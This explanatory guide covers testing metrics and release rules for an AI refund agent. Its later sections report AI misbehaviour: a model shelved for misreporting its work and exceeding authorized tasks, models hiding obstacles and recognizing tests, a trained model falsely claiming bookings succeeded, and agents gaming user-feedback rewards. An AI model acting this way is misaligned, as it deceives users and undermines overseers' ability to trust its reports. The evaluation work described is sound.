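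This calculation omits the option of gathering more evidence cheaply. If nine more days of automated checks would reduce *h* from 17% to below 2%, a short hold may be worth the lost savings. But a hold needs a deadline and a stated purpose. If nobody can say what result would end it, the retailer gives up savings without learning anything that will change its decision.

### Promoting some cases but not others

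The retailer can decide separately for each kind of return. Suppose 70% of returns contain a single item, and the new version gets 1% of these and 11% of the rest wrong, so its overall error rate is still 4%. Suppose the old version gets 2% of each kind wrong. If the retailer uses the new version for single-item returns and the old one for everything else, the overall error rate falls to 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 2% = 1.3%, and the retailer saves $42,000 a week.

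A team that compares the two versions on enough kinds of case will find one where the new version looks better by chance. The retailer should choose which kinds to compare before the canary starts or confirm the pattern on new cases.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, develop a procedure with this safeguard for deciding which cases an agent may finish alone. They tested 16 systems on 750 clinical audits, in which an agent reads a patient's record and decides, for example, whether a kidney injury followed a CT scan. The agent also states its confidence, and cases below a threshold go to a person. If the agent finishes a share *c* of cases and gets a share *a* of those right, while people resolve a share *b* of the others correctly, the reliability of the whole arrangement is:

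R = c × a + (1 − c) × b

The team chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and then froze it. A system qualified only if the lower 95% bound on its reliability for the other half reached the target, which was 76% in the main comparison. If a system failed, the team could not adjust its threshold and retest it on the same cases.

| System | Accuracy alone, first half | Cases sent to a person | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Qualified |
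|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review because its stated confidence was a poorer guide to which of its answers were wrong. The test uses a lower bound because of cases like GLM-5.2, whose estimate was just above the target but whose evidence was too weak to establish that it met the target.

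The differences in review rates are approximate because many systems use only a few confidence values and so can't hit a target precisely. Both qualified systems in the table ended well above 76%. Qwen-3.7-Plus separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than MiniMax-M3 did, yet it needed review for 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

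The results also depend on the assumption that people resolve 90% of reviewed cases correctly. Sonnet 5 would still have qualified at 68%, but GPT-5.4 would have needed 81%. The retailer would have to measure this share, because its staff caught only a fifth of the new version's errors when they relied on that version's summaries. The retailer also shouldn't rely on stated confidence alone, since some of its worst cases are confident mistakes. It can combine confidence with refund size and the number of items. The READY procedure allows a limit on severe failures, separate from the reliability target.

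Approval should cover only the conditions that the retailer tested. Hsu and colleagues similarly limit their claims about an agent to specific classes of action and a stated level of autonomy, and a new model, a new tool or broader credentials can void or narrow those claims. If the retailer approves the agent for single-item returns up to $200 and later lets it change delivery addresses, the original approval does not cover the address changes.

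### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some internal tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and reporting its work to users.

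According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Jain said the model was less prone than its predecessor to "model laziness", a tendency to slack off when a task gets difficult. That improvement did not outweigh the failures, so the behavior tests worked as guardrails and stopped the release before any customer used the model. The retailer could run a similar test on a copy of its payment system by giving each version refunds that require approval and counting how often it pays them without approval.

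Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report did not name. Without knowing the tests or their thresholds, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied a rule it had set in advance or decided after seeing the results.

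OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases when a task was difficult or impossible, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. By the rule of three, a 0% result from 100 trials would still be consistent with a true rate of 3%.

The bar did not rule out every decline in honest reporting. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on November 17, 2026, covers OpenAI's next models. According to the card, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI may have judged this decline small enough to accept, as a guardrail with a margin allows. Publishing the margin would let others check whether the decline fell within it. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing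 when it was being tested, which makes good results on behavior tests weaker evidence about live use.

### A decision table for the refund agent

The retailer runs the canary for 16 days, which gives about 2,300 cases, and decides a week later, when every case is at least seven days old. The manager who owns the returns policy signs the table before the canary starts. The retailer rolls back if any row meets its rollback condition, regardless of the other rows, and promotes only if every row passes.

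The limit of nine severe failures is a compromise between rolling back a safe version and missing a less safe one. A version as safe as the old one would reach the limit about 4% of the time, and the new version would about 56% of the time. The new version would usually trigger a rollback well before that limit, when its sequential score reached 20. The retailer could then start a second canary for single-item returns only.

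| Measure | Promote | Hold | Roll back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity of the comparison | Canary gets 4.7–5.3% of cases; refund check has results for at least 99% | Either condition fails; repair and restart | – |
| Primary: total cost per case, with each wrong case priced at $218 | Lower than the control's | Saving still uncertain | Higher than the control's on decision day |
| Guardrail: wrong cases | Upper 95% bound on the increase is below 1 point | Bound is 1 point or more | Sequential score reaches 20 |
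| Guardrail: hand-offs to staff | Upper 95% bound on the increase is below 3 points | Bound is 3 points or more | – |
| Guardrail: repeat contacts within 7 days | Upper 95% bound on the increase is below 3 points | Bound is 3 points or more | – |
| Severe failures | Fewer than 9, all of known kinds | A new kind appears; find the cause | 9 or more |
| Veto: forbidden actions, such as splitting a refund to avoid approval | None | One suspected; pause payments and investigate | One confirmed |
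| False statements in 500 reviewed cases per version | Not significantly worse | Significantly worse; read the cases | Reviewers confirm that the new version caused the rise |
| Deadline | All rows pass on decision day | Extend once, by 16 days | Still undecided after the extension |

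## Testing whether the metrics catch bad releases

The retailer's decision table will miss some bad versions and raise false alarms about some good ones. Its calculated error rates are right only if the assumptions behind them hold. The retailer can check the table with four tests, the first of which needs only old records.

### Comparing two identical versions

If the canary and the control run the same version, any alarm is false. The retailer can build such comparisons from past control traffic. The control handles about 43,000 cases in 16 days, enough for 19 random groups the size of a canary. The retailer treats each group in turn as the canary and the remaining cases as the control, then applies the table. It leaves out the cost row, because an identical version saves nothing.

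Six such periods give 114 mock canaries. The limit on wrong cases should cause false rollbacks at most about 5% of the time, and the limit on severe failures at most about 4%, so together they should roll back no more than about ten of the 114. If they roll back 17 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation, and one possible cause is a burst of errors. If a warehouse scanner breaks for a day, the agent gets more cases wrong in every group, and a sequential score that still assumes a 2% error rate rises for all of them.

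The retailer can't use old records to test whether a new canary's traffic is routed and recorded correctly. To test that, it has to install a second copy of the old version and send it 5% of live traffic. If the copy appears to perform worse, the setup is probably at fault. A live comparison takes 16 days, so the retailer might run one only after changing its release system.

### Replaying cases through a worsened version

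A metric that never changes raises no false alarms, so the retailer also has to make the agent worse on purpose and see which metrics change. It restores a copy of the order system to its state before each recorded case, then has the current agent and the worsened one handle the same request. A language model plays the customer, because the recorded replies may not make sense once the agent answers differently.

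*AgentAssay* (2026) describes faults made by changing one part of an agent: its prompt, tools, model or context. The paper also includes small changes that a good agent should tolerate, such as replacing words with synonyms. The retailer needs both kinds of change to test its metrics.

| Change to the agent | What should move |
|---|---|
| Remove the `get_scan` tool | Share of refunds that match the scanned items |
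| Change the return period in the policy text from 30 days to 60 | Share of wrong cases; false statements that reviewers find |
| Delete the rule that staff must approve refunds above $200 | Forbidden actions |
| Tell the agent to hand over every difficult case | Hand-offs to staff |
| Replace a few words in the prompt with synonyms | Nothing |

The second change would expose a gap in the retailer's refund check, which compares the amount, recipient and approval but not the return date. The worsened agent would refund a 45-day-old return, and the check would pass it.

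An overall pass rate can hide even a total failure of one function. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) put seven faults into an airline support agent. A test suite counted as detecting a fault if its pass rate fell by more than 10 percentage points and the 95% interval excluded zero. A suite of 50 hand-written tasks detected none of the seven, and a suite of 90 scenarios generated from the airline's policy detected one.

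Yadav could have predicted most of these misses. A fault can directly lower the pass rate only on tasks that it affects and that the agent passed before. If 12 of the retailer's 300 replayed cases need approval and the agent normally passes all 12, deleting the approval rule can lower the overall pass rate by at most 4 points. Yadav could identify the affected tasks in advance for five of the airline faults, and four of those five could lower the pass rate by at most 10 points.

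When Yadav removed the tool for canceling reservations, the agent failed all seven tasks that involved it, including the three hand-written ones it had passed before. But its total rose from 25 passes to 27 because its results on other tasks also changed, so the failure was visible only in those seven tasks. Even this comparison was noisy. When Yadav ran the seven tasks three more times each, the original agent passed only 3 of 21 attempts and the faulty one passed none. The retailer should therefore score the affected cases separately and run each one several times.

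The type of check also affects how clearly a fault shows up. Another fault made the agent transfer every customer to a person. On the generated airline scenarios, scores fell by only 7 points when checked against the final database state, but by 22 when a model graded the transcripts. An agent that does nothing can pass a database check, as with the empty responses in τ-bench. These results come from one small study in which the same model played the agent, the customer and the grader.

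Permission faults need their own test cases. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) created 1,084 faulty variants of ten agent workflows. The best of three ordinary test suites caught 72% of the faults when the check was for changes in tool calls and hand-offs, but only 56% when it was for forbidden tool calls. The three suites did worst on variants that removed a restriction, where they caught 19–28%. Ordinary requests can still succeed without the restriction, so the retailer should include test cases in which customers press the agent to skip approval.

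A replay can't test complaints, repeat contacts or staff overrides, because no real customer or staff member takes part.

### Applying the rule to past incidents

The retailer's bad releases include faults that nobody would have thought to inject. Microsoft suggests measuring a metric's sensitivity on a labeled collection of past tests in which the team is confident a real effect exists, and checking whether the metric moved significantly in a high percentage of them.

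For each past release, the retailer recalculates its metrics day by day, using only the data that had arrived by each date, and records when it would first have held or rolled back the release under the table's rules. Suppose staff took 24 days to discover that an earlier version had sent refunds to the wrong accounts. If following the table would have stopped that release on day 3, the retailer would have acted 21 days sooner. The retailer should test good releases too, because a rule that stopped every release would catch every incident but also block the good ones.

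Teams can find further faults to replay in published incidents, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy and Claude Code's memory bug. The memory bug is also a reason to include an hour's pause in some replays.

Few teams have enough incidents to measure the catch rate precisely. If the table would have caught six of eight bad releases, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 97%. Hindsight is also a problem. Wu, for example, tested his added checks on the incidents that had prompted them. The retailer should test each metric only on incidents that its designers did not use to develop it.

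### Recording escaped failures

The fourth test continues after promotion. Whenever someone finds an escaped failure, the retailer records which metric should have caught it and why that metric did not. The entries below are invented.

| Escaped failure | Found after | Found by | Metric it evaded | Why | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunded late returns | 41 days | Stock auditor | Share of wrong cases | Check ignored the return date | Add the deadline to the check |
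| Told customers a false rule | 56 days | Customer whose next return failed | False statements in reviewed replies | 500 reviews could not show a rise from 2% to 3% | Review more replies that mention deadlines |
| Paid a canceled card | 19 days | Customer | Severe failures | Two cases in the canary, below the limit of nine | Have the payment tool reject canceled cards |

The right fix for a miss depends on its cause. Catching the late returns requires a better definition of success, and catching the false rule requires more data. In the third case, the limit worked as designed. Lowering it to two would roll back most sound versions, so preventing the payment is a better solution.

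The record should also include the evidence that revealed each fault, because it may suggest a new metric. In one case Pandey describes, a team confirmed that its recommender had become repetitive only after measuring the variety of items per session, which it had not been monitoring.

### Estimating the failures nobody has found

A short record of escaped failures may mean that few failures escaped or that few people were looking for them. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the size of animal populations, can help distinguish the two. Ecologists mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many marked animals appear in a second catch.

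Suppose review finds 30 wrong cases, complaints reveal 20, and six cases are in both groups. Review found six of the 20 cases that customers complained about, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all wrong cases, the total is:

N = 30 × 20 / 6 = 100

The retailer has found 30 + 20 − 6 = 44 different cases, so an estimated 56 remain unseen. This estimate is rough because a result of six in 20 is compatible with a true share from about 12% to 54%, which puts the total between about 55 and 250 cases.

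The calculation assumes that the two channels are independent, meaning that a wrong case that led to a complaint is no more likely than any other wrong case to turn up in review. Both channels must also cover the same cases over the same period. If reviewers open a case because the customer complained, the retailer should not count it as found by review.

Obvious failures violate the assumption even when the channels operate separately. Suppose 200 cases are actually wrong, 40 of them obviously and 160 subtly.

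| | Obvious | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cases | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Found by review | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Found through complaints | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Expected in both | 6 | 0.5 | 6.5 |

The estimate is 30 × 20 / 6.5, or about 92, which is less than half the true number. The overlap is large because both channels find the same obvious cases, and this makes the search look more complete than it was. The retailer can reduce this error by estimating each kind of failure separately, but the subtle failures have an expected overlap of only 0.5, which is too small for a usable estimate.

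The estimate is instead too high if the channels tend to find different failures, because the overlap is then small. This happens, for example, if customers report underpayments and reviewers mostly find overpayments. The estimate also leaves out any kind of failure that neither channel can find.

### How a metric weakens under pressure

A metric can pass all these tests and become unreliable later, because people start trying to improve it. This problem is known as Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four variants:

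- **Regressional:** choosing the highest score also selects for favorable noise.
- **Extremal:** optimization leads to unusual conditions in which the old relationship no longer holds.
- **Causal:** an intervention changes the proxy without changing the goal, as when a teacher alters grades.
- **Adversarial:** people or systems with other goals exploit the proxy.

The retailer meets the regressional variant when it picks the best-looking of many versions. Suppose it tries ten prompts on 500 cases each, and every prompt really gives a 3% error rate. The standard error of each result is √(0.03 × 0.97/500), or 0.76 points. The lowest of ten results is on average 1.54 standard errors below the true rate:

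3% − 1.54 × 0.76 points = 1.8%

The retailer would believe it had cut errors by more than a third when it had changed nothing. If the prompts' true error rates did differ, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the winner would average a measured error rate of about 1.6% and a true rate of about 2.6%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this variant is the easiest to counter, because Bayesian statistics can discount the noise. The retailer can also measure the winner again on new cases.

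Staff who work to a target create the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant give an example from colonial India, which may be a legend, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect the reward. If the retailer paid reviewers for each mistake they found, the reviewers might report trivial ones. If it judged the release team by the number of escaped failures, the team would have a reason to stop looking for them.

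### Training on the measure

Training an agent on a metric can produce the extremal and causal variants, because the agent may learn behavior that raises the score without doing the task. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this by training a small model, Llama 3 8B, on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and users could not see the error. Users tended to give negative feedback when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

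Williams and colleagues then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking agent stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk users out of booking. In a separate therapy setting where only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to give it to those users while treating the others properly. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change.

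That study used no real people, but later work found milder forms of the problem in live products. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a model at Meta to predict which chatbot replies would receive a heart emoji. Across ten past versions of the chatbot, the model's average scores correlated at 0.95 with the live rate of hearts. When they trained a chatbot on these scores, hearts rose by 28% in a live test, but helpfulness scores fell by 16%. Because users often give hearts when they say goodbye, the chatbot also said "bye" in 2.8% of messages, up from 0.7%, and sometimes ended conversations for no reason. The model still predicted hearts, but hearts had become a poorer guide to whether a reply was useful. The high correlation did not reveal this risk because none of the ten past versions had been optimized for hearts.

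Agents that use tools can exploit the way a team collects its data. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) describes a coding agent that Cursor trained on its users' responses. At first, Cursor discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the agent learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the share of edits was falling and changed the reward. The retailer would create the same incentive if it trained on the refund check but left out cases marked "unknown".

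Researchers disagree about how much user feedback contributes to sycophancy in general. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how training on human preferences can increase it, while *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces it mainly to earlier stages of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) attributes some of the conflict to a common measure that doesn't separate how strongly a user's claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. This disagreement doesn't affect the Meta result, because Han and colleagues compared chatbots that differed only in how much weight training gave to hearts.

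*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that optimizing a flawed metric can be useless or harmful, depending on how often the gap between the metric and the goal is extreme. A plain count of the retailer's wrong refunds may have extreme gaps, because a $2,000 failure counts the same as a $20 one. An agent could lower the count by fixing many cheap mistakes while adding a few expensive ones.

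### Judging a metric by the decisions it changes

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a metric is useful. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) makes this point about monitors that predict when an agent's attempt at a task will fail, so that the software can restart it. The study doesn't cover rollouts.

Let *q* be the chance that the current attempt would succeed, *p* the chance that a fresh attempt would succeed with the remaining budget, *τ* the share of failing attempts that the monitor flags, and *φ* the share of successful ones that it flags by mistake. The change in the success rate is:

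G = (1 − q)τp − qφ(1 − p)

The first term counts failures that a restart turns into successes, and the second counts successes that a restart turns into failures. If half of the attempts would succeed and the monitor correctly classifies 90% of both successes and failures, G = 0.5p − 0.05. The monitor then lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points if fresh attempts never succeed, and raises it by 35 points if they succeed 80% of the time.

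Those figures were calculated, not measured. Jain and Vedam also replayed recorded attempts at programming tasks with a simple rule that restarted any attempt still unfinished after 16 model calls. The rule raised one model's success rate by 2.3 points and lowered another's by 42.3. The gain came from a single failed attempt and did not recur on new tasks. They also checked 103 choices between restarting and continuing, but the evidence was too weak to settle any of them by their strict statistical standard.

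The argument carries over to rollouts in part. An alarm about a release also has value only through the action it triggers. Suppose one release in five is harmful, and the retailer's table catches 90% of harmful releases and wrongly stops 10% of good ones. Stopping a good release for a week costs $57,000, and a harmful one loses about $26,000 for each week it stays in use. Compared with promoting everything, the average value of the table per release is:

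0.2 × 0.9 × $26,000 × weeks − 0.8 × 0.1 × $57,000

The table is worth about $100 a release if the retailer would otherwise find the fault within a week, and about $33,000 if the fault would stay hidden for eight weeks. A metric for slow, hidden failures can therefore be more valuable than an equally accurate one for failures that customers report the next day.

The comparison between restarts and rollbacks has limits. A rollback returns traffic to a version whose error rate the retailer has already measured, whereas nobody knows whether a fresh attempt will succeed after a restart. A restart also begins the task again from its original state, but a rollback doesn't recover money sent to the wrong account. Finally, a team makes perhaps 50 release decisions a year, while an agent may face thousands of restart decisions, so the team will learn much more slowly how useful its alarms are.

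### Retiring, replacing and withholding metrics

To check whether a metric still affects release decisions, the retailer can remove it from the table and reapply the table to past releases and injected faults. If no decision changes, the retailer can leave the metric out and use it only for diagnosis. A veto that has never stopped a real release should stay in the table if it still triggers when the retailer injects the forbidden action.

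The retailer should replace a metric when:

- an escaped failure shows that its definition is wrong
- developers have trained or repeatedly tuned the agent on it
- it no longer predicts the late outcome it stands in for
- it raises more false alarms between identical versions than its design allows

The new metric has to pass the same tests. The retailer should calculate both the old and new metrics for several releases before dropping the old one, and should never switch metrics during a canary.

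Some measurements should stay hidden from the people and programs that improve the agent. The retailer can show engineers the mistakes found among suspect cases but withhold the results of the 50 random weekly reviews until the release decision. It can also reserve a set of replay cases and tell engineers only whether a version passed. Each result still reveals a little about the cases, so the retailer should limit the number of attempts and replace the cases regularly.

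Withholding a metric doesn't help if the sample misses the affected customers. If an agent mistreated only 2% of customers, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a random sample of 50 cases would contain none of them 36% of the time. The retailer should also report the results of its automated checks separately for groups such as first-time customers and those with large orders, and choose the groups before it sees them.
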